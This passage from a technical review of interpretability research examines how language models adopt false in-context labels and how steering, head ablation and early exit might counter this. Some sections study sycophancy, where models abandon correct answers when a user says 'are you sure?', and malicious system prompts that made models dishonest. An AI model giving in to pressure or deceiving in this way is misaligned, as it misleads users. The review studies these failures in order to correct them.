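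Even this direction reversed during two role-play conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one about chakras, but only for questions on the conversation's topic. After the chakra conversation, the model still answered 95.0% of general science questions correctly, but its accuracy on chakra questions had dropped from 77.8% to 0%. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed hardly any.

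With false demonstrations, the new input always belongs to the topic that the context distorts, so stability on general questions is weak evidence that the direction will still work. As with the second probe, the direction could be computed from true and false answers that follow both correct and permuted demonstrations. It might still fail on a kind of false context missing from the training data, as the second probe did.

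Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, using a separate vector that normally makes the model more likely to answer "yes". After the chakra conversation, the vector made it more likely to answer "no", but after the conversation about consciousness it worked as usual. The experiment shows that a vector's effect can reverse, but it doesn't measure a loss of accuracy, because this vector favours "yes" whether or not that is the correct answer.

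How far context turns a truthful direction also depends on the layer. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) asked four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or refute statements, with and without a passage of context. For each statement, they subtracted the residual stream for the false response from that for the true one. They then measured the angle between the differences obtained with and without the passage.

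The two directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle layers, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. In three of the models, the passages that contradicted the model's knowledge also made the angle grow again in the later layers.

The useful part of a steering vector is proportional to the cosine of this angle. If the truthful direction has turned by 60 degrees, half of the push still acts along it. At 90 degrees none of the push does, and beyond that it acts in the opposite direction. A vector computed without context should therefore work best in the middle layers. However, Adarsh and colleagues found no consistent link between the angle and the probabilities of the model's answers, so a small angle doesn't guarantee that steering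 will work.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested steering on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B under malicious system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation), some of which made the models dishonest. Steering restored honest behaviour. This result is more encouraging, because it shows that an honesty direction can still work when the context pushes a model toward dishonesty.

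Whether this carries over to false labels depends on how the model represents them. A model that follows an instruction to deceive may still represent its answer as a lie, and steering can then counteract the lie. After 40 consistent demonstrations, the model may instead represent "Negative" as the right word for a favourable review in this prompt. Steering along an honesty direction would then not correct the label, because the model would not represent it as a lie.

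### Steering against a user's doubts

Researchers have tested steering more directly on sycophancy, a model's tendency to give in to a user who is wrong. As with false demonstrations, the model can answer correctly until the context misleads it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA and replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?"

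They trained probes to distinguish cases where the model abandoned a right answer from cases where it kept it. They then steered activations away from the direction the probes learned, in a small set of attention heads, in the MLPs, or in the residual stream. The table shows how often a right first answer became wrong after the challenge.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 51.7% |
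| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in the heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Steering the MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Steering the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Steering the heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, but the evidence is much stronger for Llama. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, steering reduced the number of abandoned answers in Llama from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is unlikely to be chance. The drop in Gemma, from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, could easily be chance.

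Accuracy on the second answers rose by 11 points in Gemma and 12 in Llama. Based on the reported rates, all of Llama's gain came from keeping right first answers after the challenge, while more than half of Gemma's came from correcting wrong ones. Accuracy on the first answers changed by at most 2.4 points in either model.

Steering Gemma's residual stream made almost no difference, although a probe on it had recognised sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy. An accurate probe may find a direction that the model doesn't use, which is a reason to choose steering locations by testing the effect on answers rather than by probe accuracy alone.

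The vectors also helped on other questions, though less. On MMLU, the share of abandoned answers fell from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it fell by 0.9 points in Gemma and 6.7 points in Llama. The instruction to stay truthful worked as well as steering for Llama on MMLU.

Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along Li and colleagues' truthful direction instead. Gemma's first and second answers both became more accurate, but it switched away from correct answers as often as before. The two kinds of direction were only weakly related, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22. A vector that makes answers more truthful in general may therefore not protect them from a misleading context.

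### Opinion heads

Unlike false demonstrations, which supply wrong labels, a user's "are you sure?" doesn't supply a wrong answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* also examines users who name a wrong answer, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". To find the attention heads responsible for sycophantic agreement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output from a prompt without the opinion. Some heads had a large effect several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and the researchers call these opinion heads.

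A few of these heads account for most of the effect. Patching the four leading heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% on questions where the opinion had always changed the answer. Zeroing a single head raised accuracy under a wrong opinion by up to 44 points and lowered accuracy on normal prompts by at most 6. The signal was spread over more heads in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

An obvious suspicion is that opinion heads are induction heads that copy the "B" from the user's sentence. The researchers tested this with sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once, and two criteria:

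- The prefix-matching score measures how much a head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence.
- The copying score measures how much the head's output promotes that same token.

A head counted as an induction head if it was in the top 5% on both measures. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads qualified, and none of the ten leading opinion heads did. All ten had copying scores close to zero.

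Two further experiments support this result. When the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words (for hydrogen, "the lightest and most abundant element"), eight of the ten leading heads stayed the same. Transplanting an opinion head's output into an unrelated question promoted the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as transplanting the output of a late answer-retrieval head. Opinion heads therefore seem to pass on a reference to the user's choice, which later layers turn into an answer.

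A remedy that targets token-copying heads would miss these heads, and switching off induction heads would probably leave much of this sycophancy in place. The finding applies less to the false induction heads of Halawi and colleagues, which lie late in the network and promote the labels they attend to, making them more like the late answer-retrieval heads. They also match inputs by class, which a test on random tokens doesn't measure, so some might fail that test even though they copy labels.

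The leading heads also depend on the form of the pressure. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten leading heads were the same, and some of the others seemed to suppress the model's original answer. A vector designed for one form of pressure may therefore work poorly on another, and false demonstrations differ even more.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, provide evidence that giving in to claims and learning labels from demonstrations are partly separate. They zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy, out of billions, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models then gave in to users less often and also followed reliable sources less often. But their ability to learn labels from demonstrations hardly changed, even though the labels were meaningless tokens that the models could only learn from the prompt.

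If learning labels doesn't depend on the weights behind sycophancy, fixing sycophancy could leave a model just as likely to adopt false labels. Arbitrary labels differ somewhat from flipped ones because they don't contradict anything the model knows, but the result still weakens the case for expecting a method that works against sycophancy to work against false demonstrations.

### When steering vectors are unreliable

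A steering vector can work on average and still push many answers the wrong way. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 36 sets of two-choice questions, each about a different behaviour or attitude. For each set, they computed the average difference in the residual stream between answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't, then added it at layer 13.

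On average, steering shifted answers in the intended direction, but it made the desired answer less likely on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

The vectors worked better when the differences averaged to make them pointed the same way. Suppose three pairs of answers give the differences (3, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their average, (0.33, 0), points the same way as the first difference but away from the other two. Steering also worked better when the internal states for the two kinds of answers overlapped little along the vector.

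One can measure both properties before steering. For false demonstrations, one would compute the differences between true and false labels under permuted prompts and check whether they agree with each other and with the vector. Braun and colleagues included demonstrations in some of the prompts they used to compute vectors, but not in their test prompts, so they did not measure whether steering works when demonstrations are present.

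A model can also counteract steering while it writes. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes cases where steering pushed an answer off topic and the model corrected it partway through. Some internal features associated with these corrections were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in normal answers. Such resistance could also undo the effect of truthful steering partway through a long answer, but a one-word label is too short for this to happen.

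### Newer ways to place and scale the push

The original method adds the same amount however far a head's output already lies along the truthful direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* proposes two methods that take this into account. They restored honest behaviour about as well as uniform steering, preserved more of the models' other abilities, and avoided the repetition that builds up over long conversations.

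*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) makes the intervention smaller by changing selected individual numbers in the model's internal state instead of whole outputs. Like inference-time intervention, it needs contrasting pairs, such as a question with its right answer and the same question with a wrong one, so it still requires trusted answers from some task.

*Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) found that steering corrected some wrong answers but made some right ones wrong. Its method therefore steers only when a small classifier predicts a wrong answer from the model's early response to the prompt. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.83, meaning that, given one problem the model fails and one it solves, it would rate the failed one as more likely to go wrong 83% of the time. A similar classifier could leave prompts with correct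 demonstrations mostly unsteered. It would first need training on prompts with false demonstrations, because copied errors may look different inside the model from errors in mathematics.

Researchers have also tried to separate a steering vector's wanted effect from its unwanted one. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) computed one direction for giving in to unsupported pressure and another for accepting good evidence. The two directions partly overlapped, so steering against the first also worked against the second. To remove the overlap, they made the directions perpendicular before steering. On TruthfulQA, this made steering modestly more selective, especially in the attention heads, but the benefit varied between models.

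## What the interventions cost when the demonstrations are right

The methods that resist false labels work by making the model rely less on its prompt. That helps if the labels are mistakes, but a user may also reverse two labels on purpose, or invent new ones, and want the model to follow them. Here is an invented prompt that could come from either kind of user:

> Report: The scan shows no sign of cancer. Label: Negative
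>
> Report: The biopsy found a tumour. Label: Positive
>
> Report: All blood tests came back normal. Label:

The right answer is "Negative" if the user runs a clinic and records test results, but "Positive" if the user is sorting good news from bad and has mixed up the two labels. The prompt is the same in both cases, so a model that gives both users the same answer must be wrong for one of them. No improvement to the intervention can change this, because the information that separates the two cases has to come from outside the demonstrations, such as from an instruction that defines the labels.

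According to Krishna Kumar's results on SST-2, deleting the eight flipped demonstrations would raise Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's agreement with the ordinary labels from 47.4% to 90.4%, a gain of 43 points for a user who flipped the labels by accident. A user who flipped them deliberately wants the opposite label every time. If the model always gives one of the two labels, that user's accuracy would fall by the same 43 points, from 52.6% to 9.6%.

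### How often the labels have to be wrong

Suppose an intervention raises accuracy by $g$ points on prompts with false labels and lowers it by $c$ points on prompts with right ones. If a share $p$ of all prompts has right labels, the average change in accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,g - p\,c,$$

which is positive only if $p < g/(g+c)$. For early exit in GPT-J, the averages that Halawi and colleagues report give $g = 10.3$ and $c = 1.5$, so the threshold is 0.87. Early exit pays off if more than about 13% of prompts have permuted labels. Milder errors would raise that figure, because there would be less to gain on each false prompt.

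The effect also depends on the task. Removing GPT-J's five false induction heads lowers performance by 1.3 points on average, but the changes range from a gain of 5.9 points on one sentiment dataset to a loss of 9.2 on one hate-speech dataset.

This calculation counts every permuted prompt as a mistake. In a two-class task, each point gained against the ordinary labels is a point lost for a user who reversed them on purpose. If $a$ is the share of prompts with ordinary correct labels, $m$ the share with mistaken reversals and $d$ the share with deliberate ones, the average change becomes

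$$(m-d)\,g - a\,c.$$

With $g = 10$ and $c = 1.5$, some invented mixtures of users give:

| Correct labels | Mistaken reversals | Deliberate reversals | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% | +0.8 points |
| 80% | 15% | 5% | −0.2 points |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | −1.2 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0% | −0.9 points |

Each deliberate reversal cancels the benefit of one repaired mistake, and the intervention also slightly worsens performance on ordinary prompts. Leaving it always on therefore helps overall only where mistakes are common and deliberate reversals are rare.

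### Labels with no meaning of their own

The 1.5-point drop on correct prompts may understate the loss when a model has to learn the labels from the demonstrations, because the labels in those tests were mostly ordinary words such as "Positive", which a model understands without any examples. Halawi and colleagues also ran GPT-J on SST-2 with "A" and "B" in place of "Positive" and "Negative". They wanted to know whether permuted labels merely teach the model new names for the classes, in which case the layer-by-layer predictions should look the same with meaningless names.

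With either set of labels, accuracy under false demonstrations was higher at an intermediate layer than at the final layer, but early exit beat chance only with the ordinary labels. An intermediate layer can rank "Positive" first for a favourable review because the model learned what the word means in pretraining. The model can learn that "A" stands for a favourable review only from the demonstrations, and at an intermediate layer it has not yet done so reliably.

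Early exit also improved the score with "A" and "B" without repairing the model's answers. The experimenters chose the rule that "A" is right for a positive review, and the false demonstrations used the opposite rule. The full model scored below 50% because it followed the demonstrations. Early exit raised the score to chance at best, which a model can reach by guessing.

A user who meant those labels would be worse off. If the model has no prior preference for which letter goes with which class, a false prompt under one convention is a correct prompt under the other, and the two accuracies add up to 100%. A layer that scores 50% on the false prompts also scores 50% on the correct ones, so exiting there would lose everything the model had learned from the examples. This inference comes from a test on one dataset, but the reasoning applies to any task the model can learn only from its prompt,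 including the rule-inference tasks of Jiao and colleagues.

Mixing in the model's prediction without demonstrations, as in the reversed form of context-aware decoding, should do less harm when labels are invented than when they are reversed. Suppose the model gives the intended letter a probability of 0.80 with the demonstrations and gives each of two letters 0.50 without them. An equal mixture lowers the intended letter to 0.67, so the answer stays the same. With reversed labels, the model favors the other label when it has no demonstrations. If the intended label has a probability of 0.65 with the demonstrations and 0.20 without them, the same mixture lowers it to 0.41 and changes the answer. A method can therefore pass a test with arbitrary labels but fail one with reversed labels.

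### How much learning depends on copying heads

Removing attention heads is more selective than early exit, so it might preserve the model's ability to learn from correct demonstrations. That depends on how much the ability relies on heads that copy, and researchers disagree about this.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on tasks with invented labels. In one task, the label is "Foo" if four letters repeat in pairs, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if they are random. They scored every head for prefix matching on repeated random tokens, as in the test of opinion heads, and replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random heads from the same layers. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy in percent with ten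 demonstrations.

| Task | Full model | 1% of heads, induction | 1% of heads, random | 3% of heads, induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letter pairs | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 |
| One letter, then another three times | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 |
| Fruit and animal, or furniture and profession | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 |

Guessing would score 50%. One percent of this model's heads is about ten, and removing them lowered accuracy by up to 31.6 points. To check that the heads matter because they match and copy, Crosbie and Shutova left them in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. Accuracy on the first task fell to 65.3%, close to the accuracy with the heads removed.

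Ordinary language tasks showed the same pattern. On the subjectivity dataset Subj, removing the 1% of attention heads with the highest induction scores eliminated 63.8% of what Llama-3-8B gained from ten demonstrations, compared with 11.8% when the heads were chosen at random. On SST-2, removing the high-scoring heads made the model perform worse with ten demonstrations than with none.

Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. To score a head on a task such as naming capitals, they took these steps:

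1. Record the head's average output over prompts with correct demonstrations.
2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that France might appear with Tokyo.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, once unchanged and once with the average from step 1 in place of the head's output.
4. Subtract the probability of the right answer in the first run from its probability in the second.

If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15. A high score means the head's average output conveys the task to the rest of the model, even though the demonstrations no longer show it.

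Induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But the scores are correlated, and in most models the top function vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes some heads that represent the task. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by skipping any head in the top 2% for one kind when they removed heads of the other.

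Without exclusion, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, as in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments. With exclusion, the drop in accuracy was about the same as for random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy severely. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

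### Why the results differ

Model size can't explain the disagreement. The two models Crosbie and Shutova tested are larger than all 12 in the other study, and based on the trend with size, removing induction heads from larger models should cause smaller losses.

The choice of heads explains part of it, since Crosbie and Shutova selected them by induction score alone. The tasks probably matter too. "Foo" has no meaning outside the prompt, so the model must copy the word from a demonstration. Yin and Steinhardt's 19 test tasks come largely from a collection that includes tasks like naming capitals, where the answer may not be in the prompt to copy.

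Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflicting results mainly to a difference in measurement. Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and removing induction heads did affect that measure in all but the smaller models. This helps explain the conflict with Olsson and colleagues, but not the one with Crosbie and Shutova, who measured task accuracy directly.

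Exclusion spares every head that is strong on both scores, and these heads may do much of the useful copying. The experiment therefore shows only that induction heads without a second role are mostly dispensable on these tasks, not that copying is. The same check would be useful for the five false induction heads in GPT-J, because removing any that also carry function vectors would weaken the model's representation of the task as well as its copying.

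In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) also found that in small models (0.13 to 1 billion parameters), removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt in-context learning more than removing random heads. They trained some of the models on extra snippets of repeated random tokens, which made the induction heads more active but did not reliably improve performance. These models depended less on their top induction heads than models trained only on natural text. A head's induction score is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy will fall when the head is removed.

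Other heads also contribute. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, note that a query without demonstrations leaves the task open, so a model asked to label "Donald Trump" may answer "President" when the user wanted "Male". They identify "denoising heads", which suppress information irrelevant to the task. Few of these are also induction heads, and the one they examine most closely attends almost entirely to the query.

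To separate the two mechanisms, Cho and colleagues built prompts whose eight demonstrations never include the right label, so no head can copy it. The table shows Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy in percent, averaged over six classification datasets.

| | Right label shown | Right label not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73.4 | 14.5 |
| Denoising heads off | 56.5 | 1.1 |
| Random heads off | 69.0 | 10.7 |

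Without its denoising heads, the model almost never produces the correct label if it has not seen that label. But the first row shows how much seeing the label helps. The model had to produce the exact label from its whole vocabulary, so part of the 59-point difference probably arises because nothing indicates which word the user wants. Copying supplies that word, so an intervention that suppresses copying can make the model miss it even when the model has correctly inferred the task.

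### Training a model to copy less

Ablation changes a finished model, whose parts developed together. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, instead used a method called Hapax to make training reward copying less. If a pair of adjacent tokens has already appeared in the context, the model still reads the second token of the repeated pair, but its prediction of that token doesn't count towards the training loss.

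Two models with a billion parameters each were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with Hapax, which ignored the loss on 31.7% of the tokens. The Hapax model was 66% less accurate at continuing repeated random sequences. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps of training, so the drop in accuracy came from which tokens Hapax ignored.

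The researchers then tested 34 tasks whose answers are not in the input, such as naming a capital. With five demonstrations, the normal model averaged 20.6% and the Hapax model 19.5%. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears in a demonstration by chance. When the researchers excluded such demonstrations, the normal model fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model rose to 22.1%. Function vector heads still formed in the Hapax model and still mattered for its accuracy.

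So a model can learn to infer tasks from demonstrations with much less copying, but the classification results were worse. On the three sentence-level tasks, the normal model scored 39.2% and the Hapax model only 9.4%. When demonstrations with the right answer were excluded, the normal model fell to 4.7% and the Hapax model rose to 18.1%. The normal model apparently did well on these tasks because it could reuse an answer from the prompt, which is what people want when they give a model labelled examples.

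Hapax also doesn't show that removing copying from an existing model doesn't hurt its performance, because a model that never relied on copying had all of training to develop alternatives. Both models were also weak, with average scores near 20%, although Şahin and colleagues found similar trends at 2.8 billion parameters.

### Learning a label by looking it up

For arbitrary labels, copying and learning may be the same process. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Andrew Gao and William Gao traced how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B classify sentences with labels such as "foo" and "bar". The computation resembles a lookup table:

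1. At each label in the prompt, heads in the middle layers store the class of the sentence before it. In Qwen3-4B, there are about twenty of these heads.
2. At the end of the prompt, the model computes the class of the new sentence.
3. Heads in the upper layers, which the researchers call readers, attend to the labels stored with the same class and copy them forward.

A reader closely fits Halawi and colleagues' definition of a false induction head, but when the demonstrations are right, it does what the user wants. Removing twenty of Qwen3-4B's roughly ninety readers lowered the right label's log-probability advantage by 0.74, or about all of it, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

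Selecting heads by their behavior on random tokens, as Crosbie and Shutova did, can miss the reader heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads with the highest generic induction scores suppressed the reader heads, and removing them increased the correct label's advantage.

Gao and Gao also measured how strongly the demonstrations compete with the ordinary meaning of the labels. Let $M_{\text{normal}}$ be the advantage of the label that the demonstrations support when the labels are used normally, and $M_{\text{swapped}}$ the same advantage when the two words are exchanged. Then

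$$R = \frac{M_{\text{normal}} + M_{\text{swapped}}}{2}, \qquad P = \frac{M_{\text{normal}} - M_{\text{swapped}}}{2}.$$

$R$ is the part of the advantage that follows the demonstrations, and $P$ is the part that follows the meaning of the words. In Qwen3-4B, $R$ is 2.87 and $P$ is 2.52. The advantage is the sum of the two with normal labels but only their difference with reversed labels.

The table below uses these numbers to predict roughly what happens when an intervention weakens the influence of the demonstrations but not the influence of word meaning. Its values are calculated rather than measured experimentally. A positive number means that the model follows the demonstrations on average.

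| Influence of demonstrations | Normal labels | Reversed labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 4.7 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 4.0 | −1.1 | 0.8 |
| 0% | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

An evaluation that uses only correct and false demonstrations covers the first two columns. It would show the model recovering from false labels with hardly any loss, since the right answer stays well ahead on normal prompts. The loss appears in the third column, and in the second if the user reversed the labels on purpose. This would explain why GPT-J with early exit can lose so little accuracy on ordinary labels and still do no better than chance with "A" and "B".

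The assumption that word meaning stays intact is more reasonable for removing readers than for early exit, because $P$ enters largely through the late layers and mostly bypasses the readers. The margins are also averages, so individual answers would change at different points.

One signal in the circuit makes the readers more active when some label has appeared at least twice, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken the readers' effect by adding or subtracting it. Reducing this signal would weaken the model's tendency to follow both mistakes and deliberate conventions, because the signal responds to repetition, and consistently false labels repeat just as often as correct ones.

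### Four kinds of labels to test

A fair evaluation has to include users who want the model to follow their labels. For film reviews, it could use these four conditions:

| Labels | Instruction in the prompt | Right answer for a favourable review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Labels have their usual meaning | "Positive" |
| False (reversed by mistake) | Labels have their usual meaning | "Positive" |
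| Arbitrary ("A" and "B") | Learn the labels from the examples | The letter shown with favourable reviews |
| Deliberately reversed | "Positive" marks unfavourable reviews | "Negative" |

The second and fourth conditions use identical demonstrations, so the model can learn what the user wants only from the instruction. Without it, whether the model was right would depend on which scoring rule the experimenter chose. Early exit, head removal and steering all leave the instruction in the prompt, so they could in principle pass both tests. Each condition also needs a run with the unmodified model, because even that model may not follow the instruction.

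With arbitrary labels, "A" should mark favourable reviews in half of the prompts and unfavourable ones in the other half, so that a fixed preference for one pairing isn't mistaken for learning. For methods that remove attention heads, the control should remove random heads from the same layers, and a further run should leave the function vector heads in place.

Evaluations should report the four accuracies separately. On SST-2, a method that always used the ordinary meaning of the labels might score 90% in the first two conditions, 50% in the third and 10% in the fourth. Its average of 60% would hide that it is wrong about 90% of the time when users reverse the labels on purpose.

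## How far the gains carry across tasks, models and kinds of error

Averages over datasets can hide failures too. Removing five attention heads from GPT-J closed 39% of the accuracy gap on average when the labels were fully permuted, but only 15% when half the labels were right. Halawi and colleagues also report the result for each of their 14 datasets, and the table shows how much of the gap the removal closed on seven of them. A negative number means the gap grew.

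| Dataset | Task | All labels permuted | Half permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 55% | 89% |
| Poem-Sentiment | Sentiment of lines of poetry | 31% | 66% |
| AGNews | Topic of news articles | 32% | 47% |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 95% | 36% |
| DBpedia | Topic of encyclopedia articles | 32% | 22% |
| Ethos | Hate speech | 29% | −5% |
| SICK | Relation between two sentences | 15% | −20% |
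| Average of all 14 | | 39% | 15% |

With fully permuted labels, removing false induction heads shrank the accuracy gap between correct and permuted prompts on all seven datasets. Removal works less well when only half of the labels are permuted. If half of the labels in each class are right, a false induction head adds about as much to the true label as to the false one, so removing it helps little and may discard useful information. On SICK, removing the heads lowered accuracy on correct prompts by 9.4 points and widened the gap, so accuracy on half-permuted prompts must have fallen even more.

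Results for single datasets are also noisy. On SICK, accuracy on correct prompts fell by 3.6 points in the comparison with fully permuted labels and by 9.4 points in the one with half-permuted labels, although the kind of false prompt used for comparison shouldn't affect accuracy on correct prompts. A small change on one dataset, such as the 5% on Ethos, is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

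### Percentages of a small gap

RTE has the best result in the first column mainly because its initial gap was small. The selected heads closed 95.16% of it and random heads closed 4.84%, which are the fractions 59/62 and 3/62. If the accuracies are precise to a tenth of a point, the simplest explanation is a gap of 6.2 points, of which the selected heads closed 5.9. The same reasoning gives DBpedia a gap of 35.5 points, of which the selected heads closed 11.3. DBpedia's gap therefore shrank by nearly twice as many points as RTE's, although the percentage closed was only a third as high.

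The most extreme case is MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may or may not mean the same thing. With random labels, removing the selected heads closed 116% of the gap, so the model became more accurate with random labels than with correct ones. Removing random heads closed 47%. These percentages are consistent with an original gap of only 1.9 points, which means the two interventions changed it by 2.2 and 0.9 points. Neither change is large enough to distinguish from chance on 1,000 prompts.

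Averaging such percentages gives a dataset with a tiny gap as much influence as one with a large gap. For RTE and DBpedia, the two percentages average 63%. Adding up the points first gives 17.2 out of 41.7, or 41%, which better describes how much of the damage the intervention undid.

### Other sizes and families of model

Halawi and colleagues tested early exit on instruction-tuned versions of three models. For these and the original models, the table shows the number of datasets, out of 16, on which early exit beat the full model under permuted labels.

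| Model | Original: exit layer | Datasets improved | Instruction-tuned: exit layer | Datasets improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 36 | 13 | 7 | 12 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 15 | 17 | 13 |
| GPT-NeoX | 27 | 14 | 32 | 11 |

After tuning, early exit still did better on most datasets, but on fewer than before in all three models. In GPT2-XL, the chosen exit layer also changed from 36 to 7, so a user who fine-tunes a model would have to search for the layer again.

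Llama2-7B, an untuned model, improved most consistently, with gains on all 16 datasets. According to Halawi and colleagues, it was the only one of their models trained on the amount of text that published scaling laws recommend for its size. They conclude that overthinking isn't caused by too little training. They also found no effect of model size, even between the smallest and largest Pythia models.

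The number of wins does not show how large the gains were. On average, early exit raised accuracy under permuted labels by ten points in GPT-J but by only one point in GPT-NeoX, a model about three times as large. The gap could be due to model size, the choice of exit layer or other differences between the models, and two models are too few to tell. It is even harder to generalise from the five-head removal, because Halawi and colleagues ran it only on GPT-J.

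The format of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Liu found that when prompts were plain text and contained only one label, two instruction-tuned models collapsed much as untuned models did. When Liu put the same demonstrations in the chat format that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally receives, that model's gap between the control and the misleading prompt shrank to 18 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better on the misleading prompt than on the control when both were in chat format. An intervention tuned on plain text might therefore correct an error that hardly occurs in chat.

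State-space models such as Mamba2 have no attention heads to remove; they carry earlier text forward in a fixed-size memory. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that Mamba2 and Zamba2, a hybrid of the state-space and attention designs, also learn flipped labels from demonstrations, although attention-based models gain the most from additional examples. Networks can therefore adopt false labels without copying heads.

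### Do large current models still adopt false demonstrations?

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, built a benchmark called FakeContext-Bench from 700 false theories in seven subjects, including physics, statistics and history. In one prompt, a user presents their own law of mechanics, in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and gives three worked examples that follow it. The user then asks for the actual average force on a real 4-kilogram object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The right answer is 8 newtons, but the false law gives 24.

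The table shows how six large models released in 2026 answered 3,500 such prompts. The last column, which the researchers call the Reality Rate, leaves out answers that match neither rule.

| Model | Right answer | Answer from the false rule | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 40.7% |
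| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 13.6% |

Unlike prompts with permuted labels, these prompts also state the false rule in words. To separate the effect of this statement from that of the demonstrations, Li and colleagues removed each in turn from prompts for the untuned Qwen3 models. Removing the demonstrations raised the Reality Rate by 29.8 points on average, and removing the statement raised it by 7.5. The demonstrations therefore caused most of the harm, at least in these smaller models.

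Some of the "wrong" answers may be attempts to be helpful. A user who has just explained a theory may want to see it applied, even if the question asks for the actual force. Deliberately reversed labels create the same ambiguity, but here the word "actual" makes applying the false rule a less reasonable reading.

Larger models in the Qwen3 family did no better. The Reality Rate was 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 27.7% at 4 billion, 27.5% at 8 billion and 24.1% at 14 billion. Most of the drop comes from the largest model, although Li and colleagues describe it as an overall decline with size. Over the same range of model sizes, accuracy on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%.

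Further training had a larger effect. Symbol Tuning, which teaches models to rely on demonstrations by giving them arbitrary labels, lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's Reality Rate from 27.5% to 9.8%. The researchers' own training method, which mixes demonstrations that apply to the question with ones that don't, raised the rate to 34.0% in that model and from 20.5% to 43.3% in Llama3.1-8B. So a fix that works on one version of a model might have to correct a much stronger or weaker error after the developer's next round of training.

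### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

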